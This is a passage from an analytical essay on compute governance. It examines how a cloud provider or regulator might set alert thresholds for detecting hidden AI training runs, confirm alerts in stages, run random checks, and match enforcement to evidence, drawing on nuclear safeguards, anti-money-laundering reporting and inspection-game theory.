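| 0.1% | 86% | 1,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 0.02% | 73% | 200 | 1 in 28 |
| 0.001% | 46% | 10 | 1 in 3 |

Every usable threshold is at the far left of the curve, yet researchers often summarise a detector by the area under the whole curve, where 1 is perfect. The part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 0.02% can add at most 0.0002 to that area, so two detectors could have almost the same score even if one caught 73% of violations at that rate and the other caught none.

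A real curve is probably worse at the left end than this one, because some innocent work closely resembles training. Suppose 1 innocent workload in 1,000 scores as high as a typical violation. To reach a false positive rate of 0.02%, the provider would then need a threshold that misses about 80% of violations.

### Cost, a fixed cap or review capacity

One way to choose a threshold is to minimise expected cost. Let F be the cost of a false alert, including the customer's trouble, and M the harm that an alert about a real violation would prevent. An alert is worth raising if the chance of a violation times M exceeds the chance of innocence times F. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, that means raising an alert when

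likelihood ratio > (F / M) × odds of innocence

The likelihood ratio here is for the workload's exact score, not for all alerts together, and it equals the slope of the curve at that point. If F is $200, M is $10 million and 1 workload in 100,000 is a violation, the ratio has to exceed 2. On the bell-curve assumption, the provider would then raise about 12,300 false alerts a day. If M were $100,000, the ratio would have to exceed 200, and the provider would raise about 400 false alerts a day.

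A regulator could instead cap the false positive rate, which requires no estimate of harm or of the base rate. *SNIF* (2010), a proposal to find undeclared nuclear reactors by the neutrinos they emit, uses this method. Its operators would estimate the neutrino count from known sources and report a hidden reactor only if the actual count exceeded that estimate by a margin based on how many false alarms they could tolerate.

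A strict cap on false alerts can leave a detector nearly unable to catch gradual changes. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 sensor channels per megawatt, each tested once a second, or 8.64 billion tests a day. Allowing one false alert every ten days puts the threshold 6.8 standard deviations from normal. By the paper's formulas, a fault that shifted a reading by two standard deviations would take about two weeks on average to raise an alert, if the readings were independent. The paper recommends using hard limits only for immediate dangers and accumulating evidence over time to detect slower faults.

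The simplest method is to set the threshold by how many alerts the team can review. If a million workloads run each day and the team can review 200 alerts, the false positive rate can be at most 200 / 1,000,000, or 0.02%. The provider would rank the day's workloads by score and review the top 200. At 20 minutes per alert, this would take about eight shifts, and it would catch about seven of the ten violations in the table. However, look-alikes can fill the queue. If 1,000 batch-inference jobs score higher than a disguised training run every day, nobody will ever review the run.

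Fitting the threshold to capacity also implies a dollar cost for a missed violation, even if nobody meant to set one. At 0.02%, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is about 430. With a $200 false alert and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the cost formula gives that threshold only if a miss costs about $46,000. That figure may be reasonable for a stolen account, but it is surely too low for a hidden frontier run.

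### Very large harm with an unknown probability

The threshold that minimises expected cost, which seems the natural choice when a miss could be catastrophic, depends heavily on a base rate that nobody knows. If a miss costs $10 million, then as the base rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the required likelihood ratio rises from 0.02 to 200 and false alerts fall from about 127,000 a day to 400. If a miss costs $10 billion, the required ratio stays below 1 over the whole range. The provider would then have to review even some workloads whose scores suggested they were innocent, and would face at least 45,000 false alerts a day.

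A cap or a capacity limit gives a stable threshold, but only because it doesn't account for how severe the harm is. The same threshold would apply to a hidden frontier run and a minor breach of contract.

It seems best to use the cost calculation to decide how many reviewers to hire, and then to set the daily threshold according to how many alerts they can review. In the bell-curve example, going from 200 to 400 reviews a day would catch one more violation for every 350 extra reviews. Each additional violation caught would cost about $70,000, or about $7 million if violations were 100 times rarer. Both figures are below $10 million, so the extra reviewers would be worth hiring even though the ideal threshold remains unknown.

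In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue for accepting many false alerts because they would rather wrongly label a workload "potentially training" than miss a real training run, particularly if future models could be dangerous. They assume that unnecessary inspections would be a small burden, because only a few companies can finance frontier training and only a few providers can host it.

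That argument is much weaker for a cloud with a million workloads. False alerts use up reviewers' attention, make them slower to believe the next alert, and repeatedly affect the same customers. A provider can tolerate many false alerts at a stage where software closes them using existing records, but far fewer once a person has to read each one or a customer has to answer questions.

### The nuclear inspectors' threshold

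The International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience setting thresholds by false alarm probability. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They compare the amount of material a plant should have with the amount the plant measures, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Because of measurement errors, even a plant that has diverted nothing rarely gets a difference of exactly zero. The agency's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* describes treating the difference as significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations of the measurement error, depending on the false alarm probability the inspectors want.

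That glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable probability, while the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gave 5% or less. Both editions say a low probability limits the number of discrepancies inspectors have to investigate. Researchers have continued to use the older figure. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021), for example, uses benchmarks of 5% false positives and 90% detection. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) says that a group of technical advisers offered the agency's original targets in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

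If measurement errors follow a bell curve, an honest plant's result will be more than two standard deviations from zero, in either direction, 4.6% of the time, and more than three away 0.27% of the time. A threshold of two standard deviations therefore meets the older limit of 5%, but limiting false alarms to 1% requires about 2.6, or 2.3 if inspectors test only for losses.

These percentages apply to one test of a plant's accounts. If 100 plants each closed their accounts once a year, a 1% false alarm rate would produce one false alarm a year. The power detector of Kimpson and colleagues, also set at 1%, would produce 2.9 false alarms a day at a single site, because it runs its test every five minutes.

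A test's false alarm probability also isn't enough to tell how large a loss it can detect. The agency considers 8 kg of plutonium enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out. To detect a loss of that size 90% of the time with 1% false alarms, the standard deviation of the measurement error would have to be below about 2.2 kg. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, at 0.5% to 1% of throughput. For a plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, the discrepancy would be 40 to 80 kg. If the standard deviation were 40 kg, the same test would detect an 8 kg loss only 1.7% of the time, barely above its 1% false alarm rate.

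A compute regulator that capped false alerts would have the same problem unless it also specified the smallest hidden run a detector must catch and how often the detector must catch runs of that size.

### Confirming an alert with a second test

When the agency finds a broken seal or a gap in a camera's recording, its inspectors measure the material to find out whether any is missing. A compute provider can likewise treat its first alert as a reason to run a second test.

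At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an alert from a test with a likelihood ratio of 32 means a 3% chance of a violation. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raises an alert, the odds of a violation rise to 32 × 32 to 999, a probability of 51%. Among a million workloads, the first test flags 989 of the 1,000 violations and 30,569 innocent workloads. The second test also flags 978 of those violations and 935 of those innocent workloads, so requiring both alerts lowers the detection rate only from 98.9% to 97.8%.

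The provider could get the same number of false alerts by using one test with a higher threshold, but detection would fall to 85% in the bell-curve example. The second test does better because it adds new information, whereas a higher threshold only discards the weaker alerts.

More sensors can have a similar effect. *Networked Decision Making for Poisson Processes* (2012) analyses a network of radiation detectors that combine their counts to look for nuclear material. Going from eight sensors to ten, with the same decision rule, cut the upper bound on the chance of a false alarm from 20% to about one in a million. But according to the paper, its cautious method of setting the threshold made the chance of detection impractically small.

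### When the same innocent workload fools both tests

The gain shrinks if the tests are not independent, as when the second is another classifier using the same telemetry. Suppose some of the 30,569 false alerts come from look-alikes that always fool both tests, while the second test flags the usual 3.06% of the others:

| Share of false alerts that fool both tests | False alerts after the second test | Share of alerts that are right |
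|---|---|---|
| None | 935 | 51% |
| 10% | 3,899 | 20% |
| 50% | 15,753 | 6% |
| All | 30,569 | 3% |

The second test loses most of its value if even a tenth of the false alerts are look-alikes. If all of them are, the provider does twice as much analysis and precision stays at 3%.

The provider could not detect this problem from the second test's published false positive rate, which could be 3.06% across all innocent workloads and still be 100% among those the first test flagged. The provider therefore has to measure the second test's false positive rate on innocent workloads that have already raised an alert.

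Rahman and Tajdari's detector and Gargiulo and Kulp's detector each caught less than half of disguised training in the hardest cases. If two independent tests each catch half and the provider requires both to flag a job, it will catch only a quarter. A negative result from a second classifier is therefore a poor reason to close a case. It is safer to require evidence of innocence, such as a bill showing that the job was too small to matter.

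### Stages for a compute alert

It makes sense to put the cheapest and least intrusive checks first. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they divide a sample among two or three methods and use the most precise one as little as possible. For a million workloads, 1,000 of them violations, the stages might work as follows. Only the telemetry rates come from measurements, and the others are invented:

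| Stage | Violations left | Innocent workloads left | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry raises an alert | 989 | 30,569 | 3% |
| Billing records close jobs that are too small (90% of the innocent) | 989 | 3,057 | 24% |
| Customer records and declarations clear 80% of the innocent and 5% of violators | 940 | 611 | 61% |
| External power measurement clears 70% of the innocent and 5% of violators | 893 | 183 | 83% |

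Inspectors would have to visit or question about 1,080 customers instead of 31,600. But detection would fall from 98.9% to 89%, because some violators would escape through false declarations or successful disguises. Each additional stage would lower detection further, so a provider should add one only if it removes many false alerts.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar steps for inspectors who reach an unclear result under a treaty. The inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or staff more closely. If doubts remained, they would ask to see more than the agreement normally allowed, such as fuller test results and eventually the code.

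### Which evidence is independent

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, for activities that use thousands of chips for several months:

1. Security features inside the chips keep signed records of the work they do.
2. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips.
3. Analog sensors measure properties such as power draw, while trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work.
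4. Whistleblower programmes let employees report violations.
5. Inspectors interview employees.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations on their own.

Baker and colleagues use "independence" mainly to mean that each layer could verify compliance if a state defeated the others. To reduce false alerts, the layers must also make different mistakes about innocent work. Many of the technologies for these layers do not exist yet, so nobody has measured how often two layers would be wrong about the same job.

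The chip records, network taps and analog sensors are all used to detect differences between a declaration and what the chips did. An honest mistake in the declaration could therefore raise an alert in all three. Their agreement would show only that the declaration was wrong, so the three alerts count as a single piece of evidence about whether the customer was hiding training.

Other innocent causes can affect one monitoring layer but not another, so a second layer can help explain the alert. An inspector with a power sensor must estimate how much computing the chips could have done with the energy they used. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume the customer runs the chips efficiently, because otherwise a violator could hide extra work. But if inspectors assume 50% of peak speed and an honest customer manages only 35%, 30% of the estimated computing will have no explanation.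 A network tap would avoid this error because it samples the data the chips actually exchanged. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping inefficient customers reach the expected speed.

Whistleblowing and interviews are much less independent of each other. A developer that told only a few loyal employees about a violation could defeat both, and an employee who misunderstood a project might give the same wrong account in a tip and in an interview. Intelligence agencies are the most independent source because they can look for undeclared data centres without the host's cooperation, unless their information comes from the same employees.

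A cloud provider has fewer options. Its billing records and telemetry come from separate systems, and a job's size doesn't depend on whether its power use resembles training, so alerts based on the two should mostly be wrong about different jobs. Ansari points out that current chip counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so an external power meter provides an independent check against tampering. But the counters and the meter can both produce a false alert when an innocent workload really does draw power like training. Declarations and customer records both depend partly on what the customer says. The best confirmation for a telemetry alert is therefore probably a record the provider made itself, followed by a check of the actual work.

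### Linking jobs across accounts and providers

Closing small jobs from the billing record lets a developer avoid further checks by splitting a large run into small ones. To prevent this, Seferis and Fist propose adding up each customer's jobs. Providers would verify customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using identifiers instead of names.

Each provider would compare a job's total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines with set limits. A job above all three limits would be labeled training, a job above only one or two potentially training, and a job below all three neither. For each customer, the central body would then add up suspicious jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. The central body would order an inspection if the combined total or rate was too high.

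This approach is hard to evade because, as Seferis and Fist observe, a customer can disguise a run only by adding activity to it, which cannot bring it below a limit on size or speed. The main exception would be training split across sites that hardly needed to communicate, but the published experiments they cite used only 32 H100s.

Seferis and Fist do not measure a false positive rate, but it would probably be very high among large customers under their proposed limits. They want a speed limit low enough that training a frontier model would take three to four years. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at peak speed. Their method uses the hardware's theoretical capacity, so any customer with a cluster of that size would exceed the limit, even one that only ran a chatbot. A country with 300 such customers could manage to inspect them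 all, but exceeding the limit would be little evidence of a violation.

Adding up jobs over time would flag smaller customers too. Seferis and Fist's method checks every possible period, so a customer that ran month-long jobs continuously on 500 rented H100s would reach 10^26 operations after about six years of ordinary work. Counting only the last 18 months, the longest they expect a developer to spend on one training run, would remove most of these alerts.

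Linking can also join unrelated customers. Violators may use shell companies, so matching names is not enough, and the central body would have to compare owners, addresses and payment details. Comparing 10,000 customers involves about 50 million pairs, so wrongly matching one pair in a million would produce about 50 false links. Resellers and universities would be especially difficult, because many unrelated users may share one account.

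Innocent activity can also trigger the data-exchange test. Seferis and Fist would set its limit by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in training, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each and 100,000 updates, the product is 200 petabytes. Dividing by 1,000 gives 200 terabytes, which a company might exceed by copying its video archive to a second provider.

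Linking jobs helps find split runs and check whether a small job really is small. But a link should count only as a reason to examine the jobs, because the same customer can own two large, unrelated jobs.

### Random checks of unflagged work

Staged confirmation cannot reveal what the detector missed, because every stage starts with an alert. To find misses, an inspector has to check some workloads or facilities that have not triggered an alert.

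Nuclear inspectors use a formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is how many of them are false and β is the acceptable chance of choosing none of the false ones. The IAEA commonly aims for a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of choosing at least one false item. If 1 of 500 computing facilities hid training, those levels would require 450, 250 and 100 inspections. If 5 did, the numbers would fall to 185, 65 and 22. This assumes that an inspector always recognises a violation at a chosen site.

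A single round of checks is therefore unlikely to catch a lone violator, but a run that lasts months gives inspectors several chances. If they chose 50 of the 500 facilities at random each month, a three-month run would have a 27% chance of being inspected, even if it never raised an alert.

Random checks can also help show how often the detector misses hidden runs. Suppose that in one year alerts lead to nine hidden runs, and random checks of a tenth of all unflagged facilities find one more. The best estimate is that the detector missed about ten runs and caught about 47% of the total. Because only one run was found by random checks, this estimate is very rough, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 90%. Still, that one find could be the first sign that a published detection rate of 98.9% does not hold for real violators.

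Checks should be concentrated on the workloads where a violation would matter. Suppose 10,000 of a million workloads are large enough to be part of a frontier run. By the rule of three, 300 clean checks among those 10,000 would limit undetected violations to about 100, while 300 clean checks spread over all the workloads would limit them only to about 10,000. Small jobs still need an occasional check, or violators will learn that small jobs are never checked.

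At some nuclear fuel plants, operators continually submit their production data to an electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice, so operators must commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them. A compute regulator could similarly require time-stamped declarations before choosing which jobs to inspect, so that customers could not correct the paperwork after learning of a visit.

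When a random check finds a hidden run, the provider should reproduce its disguise in planted tests and find out which stage would have cleared it.

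## Enforcement when most alerts are innocent

In the previous section's example, 1,076 workloads were still flagged after four stages of checks, and 183 of them were innocent. Suspending every flagged customer at that point would harm the 183 innocent ones, and suspending customers after the first telemetry alert would have harmed 30,569. A provider therefore needs separate thresholds for looking at a workload and for acting against the customer. The first can be low because reading a bill does the customer no harm, but the second should rise with the harm the action would do to an innocent customer.

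### Matching the response to the evidence

The cost rule for raising alerts also works for choosing responses. If a response costs F when the customer is innocent and prevents harm worth B when the customer is a violator, it is better than doing nothing once the chance of a violation exceeds F / (F + B). The table applies this rule to a customer who rents 8,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, so a lost day costs $384,000. All figures are illustrative.

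| Response | Cost if the customer is innocent | Harm prevented if not | Chance of a violation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Almost nothing | Little by itself | Any |
| Ask the customer | $500 | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| Demand records | $10,000 | $1 million | 1% |
| Report to the regulator | $50,000 | $2 million | 2.4% |
| Inspect the site | $200,000 | $5 million | 3.8% |
| Pause the job for a day | $384,000 | $1 million | 28% |
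| Suspend the account for two weeks | $5.4 million | $10 million | 35% |
| Penalise | A fine and a damaged reputation | Mostly future violations | Set by law |

The last column compares each response with doing nothing, which makes the harsher ones look better than they should. Suspension prevents $5 million more harm than an inspection but costs an innocent customer about $5.2 million more, so it is the better choice only when the probability that the customer is guilty exceeds about 51%. A pause costs more than an inspection and prevents less harm, so it makes sense mainly as a way to stop a job until inspectors arrive. Running the job at half speed would cost the customer roughly half as much as a pause.

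The urgency of a pause also depends on when the harm occurs. A hidden training run does most of its harm once the model is finished, so pausing it in the first week gains little. Someone mining cryptocurrency on a stolen account does harm every hour, and the innocent account holder pays for it. A quick pause therefore helps the customer, as long as the provider can tell the thief's jobs from the customer's own.

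The same evidence can justify quite different responses, depending on the base rate. For the four stages of checks, the strongest response the table supports would be:

| Latest check | If 1 workload in 1,000 is a violation | If 1 in 100,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry alert | 3%: report | 0.03%: keep watching |
| Billing records | 24%: inspect | 0.3%: ask the customer |
| Customer records and declarations | 61%: suspend | 1.5%: demand records |
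| External power measurement | 83%: suspend | 4.6%: inspect |

A provider that doesn't know the base rate can't tell whether a workload that fails all four checks is 83% or 5% likely to be a violation. Inspection is worthwhile at either probability, but suspension is worthwhile only at 83%, so the provider should normally inspect first.

### How long to wait before acting

Signals often arrive one after another, so a provider has to decide how many to collect before it acts. Ogut, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, study this problem for computer networks where few users are hackers. Responding to every signal wastes money on false alarms, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. They propose a waiting-time policy, which sets how long to wait after a signal before acting on it. They calculate the best waiting time by dynamic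 programming, which works out a sequence of decisions backwards from the last one.

The optimal policy is hard to use in practice, so they also derive a "myopic" one that looks only a short way ahead. In their simulations, it behaved much like the optimal policy and did better than two common alternatives: a Bayes policy, which acts on the current probability of guilt, and an m-strike policy, which acts after a fixed number of signals.

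Counting strikes ignores the evidence from days without a flag. Suppose a detector flags violators on half of all days and innocent customers on 5% of days, and 1 customer in 10,000 is a violator. A flagged day multiplies the odds of a violation by 10, and a quiet day roughly halves them (0.5 / 0.95). Three flagged days in a row raise the chance of a violation to about 9%. Three flagged days scattered over a month leave it far below 1 in 10,000, because the 27 quiet days outweigh them. A three-strikes rule would treat both patterns alike, and it would catch 19% of innocent customers every month.

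With this detector, a typical violator would reach even odds after about 11 days. That is an eighth of a 90-day training run, which may be an acceptable delay, but it would be far too long for a stolen account. The calculation also fails for look-alikes because their flagged days are not independent.

### Deterrence when penalties hit innocent companies

A penalty deters a company only to the extent that breaking the rule makes the penalty more likely. If a company cares only about its average payoff, it will comply when

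(chance of a penalty if it violates − chance if it complies) × fine > gain from violating

Png (1986) first showed that failing to punish the guilty and punishing the innocent do equal damage to deterrence, and *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) gives the derivation. Deterrence depends on the gap between a violator's chance of being punished and an innocent company's chance. Letting off one more violator in a hundred narrows that gap by one percentage point, as does punishing one more innocent company in a hundred.

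Suppose hidden training is worth $10 million to a company and the fine is $20 million. The fine deters the company only if violating raises its chance of being fined by more than 50 percentage points. If the regulator fines 60% of violators and 1% of innocent companies, violating raises that chance by 59 points and adds $11.8 million to the company's expected fines, so the company complies. If the regulator accepts weaker evidence, it might fine 70% of violators but 25% of innocent companies. Violating then raises the chance by only 45 points and adds $9 million to expected fines, so the company violates, even though the regulator now catches a larger share of violators.

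Rizzolli and Stanca tested the idea on students in Milan. Each student had €10 and could steal another €10 from a partner, at the risk of a €10 fine. When every thief and nobody else was fined, 29% of students stole. That rose to 81% when half the thieves escaped the fine, and to 87% when half the honest students were fined. In a second experiment, where each of 144 students made a single decision, 75% stole when half the thieves escaped and 92% when half the honest students were fined. False penalties increased theft more than missed thefts did, apparently because a fine hurts more when it leaves someone with nothing. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted the starting sums to cancel that effect. The direction of the effect is what the theory predicts, but students playing for ten euros are a poor guide to how AI companies behave, and no regulator would fine half of all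 honest companies.

For most compute customers, the effect would be tiny. Even if a regulator fined everyone who failed all four checks in the staged example, only 183 of 999,000 innocent workloads (0.02%) would draw a fine. The effect is much larger for look-alikes. If a company's lawful batch inference would draw a fine half the time anyway, hiding training among its inference jobs can raise its chance of a fine by at most 50 percentage points. The fine in the example then no longer deters the company, which is also well placed to hide training this way.

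A regulator should aim for enough deterrence rather than the most possible, because the threshold that deters most also punishes many innocent workloads. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) shows that the gap between a client's chance of being flagged if guilty and if innocent is widest when the threshold sits at the score that guilty and innocent clients are equally likely to produce. The base rate doesn't affect this threshold, because each client compares only its own two chances. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the threshold has a false positive rate of about 1.9% and a gap of 96 points, so fining on alerts alone would punish about 19,000 innocent workloads in a million. A threshold with a false positive rate of 0.02% would punish 200 and still give a gap of 73 points, which is enough to deter the company in the example.

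Economists disagree about how far the theory applies. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, separates mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. Committing a crime does not remove the risk of being convicted of someone else's, so that risk hardly affects the decision to commit one. In compute monitoring, classifying inference as training is a mistake about the act, while blaming an account holder for a thief's jobs is a mistake about identity. On Lando's argument, the second mistake is unjust but does little to weaken deterrence. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that wrongful convictions do lower it in general. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, adds that frequent wrongful convictions reduce the stigma of a criminal record. Suspensions would likewise carry little stigma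 if half the industry had at some point been suspended by mistake.

### Violators respond to the detector

Violators can change the base rate, which has so far been treated as fixed. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party who may break the rules, each choosing the best reply to the other. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a fare is €3, the fine is €60 and checking a passenger costs €1.50. Passengers do equally well by paying or dodging when the chance of a check is 3 / 60, or 5%. Inspectors break even when the share of dodgers is 1.50 / 60, or 2.5%. At those two rates, neither side gains by changing what it does.

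False alarms change the inspector's calculation. Let v be the share of operators who violate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Let S be what the inspector gains by catching a violation instead of missing it, and E the cost of a false alarm. Inspecting exactly pays for itself when

v × d × S = (1 − v) × f × E

If violations were more common than this, the inspector would always inspect, and operators would stop violating (assuming that certain inspection is enough to deter them). If violations were rarer, the inspector would stop and violators would return. Rearranging gives the odds of a violation before an alarm:

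v / (1 − v) = (E / S) × (f / d)

An alarm multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, d / f. The detector's error rates then cancel out, so the odds after an alarm are E / S.

Suppose a false alarm costs $100,000 and catching a violation is worth $10 million. The odds that an alarm is right are then 1 to 100, so about 1% of alarms are right. With a likelihood ratio of 32, about 1 operator in 3,200 would violate. A detector with ten times that ratio would cut this to 1 in 32,000, but still only about 1% of its alarms would be right, because the fall in the base rate exactly offsets the improvement. In practice, violators would take time to learn about the new detector, so precision should rise at first and then fall back as they give up. A regulator who judged the detector by precision would mistake this deterrence for a decline in performance.

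Real behaviour does not follow the model exactly. In equilibrium, Munich's fines should have covered the cost of the checks, but according to a 1997 newspaper report cited by Avenhaus, inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. He suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors, and that the checks took too little account of differences between passengers. The same could happen to a compute regulator whose inspections followed a pattern.

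An inspector can do better by committing to a policy in advance. In another version of Avenhaus's game, the inspector always inspects and announces a false alarm rate just high enough that the operator gains nothing by violating, so the operator complies. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this kind of leadership as a natural part of the theory. The commitment is hard to keep because every alarm is then false. After some years without a correct alarm, a finance ministry would probably ask why it was paying for inspections.

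A detector can reduce violations, but a poor one can increase them. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models a firm that can manually check any user's activity, whether or not an intrusion detector has flagged that user. Suppose checking a user is worthwhile when there is at least a 1% chance that the user is hacking, and hackers give up only if the firm checks at least 80% of them. Without a detector, the share of users who hack settles at 1%. If a detector catches 90% of hackers and flags 10% of honest users, the firm can limit its checks to flagged users, and the share who hack falls to about 0.1%.

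If the detector catches only 60%, checking flagged users is not enough to deter anyone, so the firm must also check some unflagged users. It will do so only if hacking among unflagged users reaches 1%. Since hacking is more common among flagged users, the overall rate has to be higher, about 2.2%, which is more than double the rate with no detector. *The value of intrusion detection systems in information technology security architecture* (2005) reaches the same general conclusion, that a detector is worth having only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value that depends on what hackers gain and risk. For compute monitoring, the danger is that a provider buys a mediocre detector and then stops checking workloads that raise no alert.

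The number of correct alerts is a poor measure of how well monitoring works. Ten confirmed violations among a million workloads could mean that there were only ten and the detector found them all, or that there were 1,000 and it found 1%. Distinguishing these cases requires planted tests and random checks.

### Fines that bury the useful reports

Companies that must report suspicions respond to incentives as well. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models a bank that watches a payment and decides whether to report it. Both watching and reporting cost money. The bank sees a signal of how likely the payment is to be laundering, but the government sees only whether the bank reported it. The government puts different effort into investigating reported and unreported payments. It fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, but does not fine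 it for reporting an innocent customer.

With a very low fine, the bank doesn't bother to watch payments. With a moderate fine, it watches them and reports only the suspicious ones, which is the best outcome. With a high fine, it reports the unsuspicious payments too, because each has a small chance of turning out to be laundering. The bank starts doing this when

fine × chance of laundering × chance the government finds it > cost of a report

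Once the bank reports everything, the government learns nothing from a report. Prosecutions fall to the level they would have with no reports, and society is worse off than it would be without fines because it also pays for the monitoring and reporting. Takáts concludes that the more harmful laundering is, the lower the fine should be, because the government will investigate harmful crimes harder anyway, which already raises the bank's risk of being caught failing to report.

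The same condition determines which workloads a compute provider would report. Suppose a report costs $500 and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported hidden run. With a fine of $100 million, the provider would report any workload with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a violation. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a workload that triggers a telemetry alert has a 1 in 3,100 chance of being a violation, so the provider would forward all 30,600 alerts without reading any bills.

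Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. A $10,000 fee would raise the provider's cut-off for reporting to about 1 in 950. The provider would then report only alerts that survived the billing check, which have about a 1 in 310 chance of involving a hidden run. Cutting the fine to $10 million would have a similar effect without a fee, since the cut-off would move to 1 in 2,000. That fine could still make monitoring worth the expense. If ten hidden runs a year each had a 10% chance of discovery, ignoring them would cost the provider an average of $10 million a year.

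The result depends heavily on assuming that a report carries no detail. A compute provider could attach the power readings, the bill and its own estimate of the chance of a violation, and the regulator could then read the strongest reports first. Overreporting would still waste money, but it would do less damage to the information the regulator gets.

### Evidence on crying wolf

Takáts finds the American record consistent with the model. Fines rose, including $50 million paid by AmSouth Bank, and banks filed more reports. Over the same period, prosecutions for money laundering fell, while estimates of its volume stayed stable. Regulators also complained of "defensive filing". But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, so the trends don't show that the extra reports caused the fall.

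Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied Italy, which in 2009 stopped relying on fixed criteria and asked banks to judge risks themselves. The share of analysed reports that the authorities dismissed rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, then was 13.1%, 4.0% and 5.4% in the next three years. The researchers interpret the rise as banks crying wolf and attribute the later fall largely to a new computer system at the agency that receives the reports. A simpler explanation is that banks needed a year or two to learn the new rules.

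Their statistical evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They infer how strict banks were partly from the number of reports, so a link between strictness and reporting is built into the measure. Their argument also depends on stricter banks being associated with less laundering, but the regression table shows slightly more. They had no data on missed laundering and inferred from their model that it fell. The reform also did not isolate the effect of higher fines, which is the subject of Takáts's model.

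Other results are mixed. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gara and others that found Italian banks reported more with no loss of quality, and earlier research that found the same kind of reform reduced overreporting in the Netherlands but not in the United States. Pressure on banks evidently doesn't always make the useful reports harder to find. The details of the rules and what the authorities do with the reports seem to matter at least as much as the pressure.

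The US Treasury has accepted part of the diagnosis. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks' programmes on whether they work. FinCEN's announcement quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticising Washington for asking banks to "measure success by the volume of paperwork". The proposal would let banks move staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. If a bank had set up its programme properly, supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first, according to FinCEN's summary. The proposal replaced one from July 2024, and the public had until 9 June 2026 to comment.

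In Takáts's terms, the proposal would lower the expected fine for an occasional missed report while keeping the penalty for having no proper programme. That would be sensible if banks file so many reports because they fear fines. But FinCEN's summary lists no fee or penalty for useless reports, so a cautious bank could go on filing them. The proposal's effect would also depend heavily on how examiners judge effectiveness, since few banks ever learn what became of their reports.

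### What innocent customers need

Even famous people can be reported by mistake. Takáts mentions that a bank falsely reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering. Automatic action can go wrong on a larger scale, as it did when the Illinois supercomputing centre's system blocked many benign triggers.

If an innocent customer has a 0.1% chance of a mistaken pause each day, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. Look-alike customers would face pauses much more often. Some companies would move to a provider that asked fewer questions, and others might give up lawful work that tends to raise alerts. Rizzolli and Stanca cite the same concern from the economics of law, that fear of wrongful punishment discourages useful activity.

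The most useful safeguard is prompt notice. A customer who knows which job triggered the alert, which rule it may have broken and what evidence would settle the matter can often clear it up in a day. Notice also warns violators, but this is less of a problem than in a police search of an office, because the provider already holds the bills and telemetry and can save them before notifying the customer. A violator could still copy an unfinished model elsewhere, so in serious cases the provider might first ask the regulator for a short delay in giving notice.

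An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and who can restore the account at once. That person should see the first reviewer's written reasons, because analysts often reach decisions they can't properly explain. For look-alikes, a successful appeal should also produce an exception with an expiry date, or the customer will soon have to appeal again for the same reason.

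Time limits reduce the damage when everything else fails. A pause could lapse after 24 hours unless the regulator renewed it based on new evidence. For the customer with 8,000 chips, this would cap the loss at $384,000, compared with $5.4 million if the case waited two weeks in a queue. The limit also gives the provider a strong reason to have reviewers available before it pauses anything.

Compensation would help innocent customers and might also restore some deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca cite a 2007 argument by Fon and Schaefer that making the state pay for wrongful convictions can partly offset the harm those convictions do to deterrence. In the earlier example, a regulator that fined 25% of innocent companies no longer deterred violations. If it later repaid those companies in full, complying would again cost nothing, and the 70% chance of a $20 million fine would make violating cost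 an expected $14 million, more than the $10 million gain. This works only if the regulator can tell afterwards which companies were innocent.

### Liability rules for compute providers

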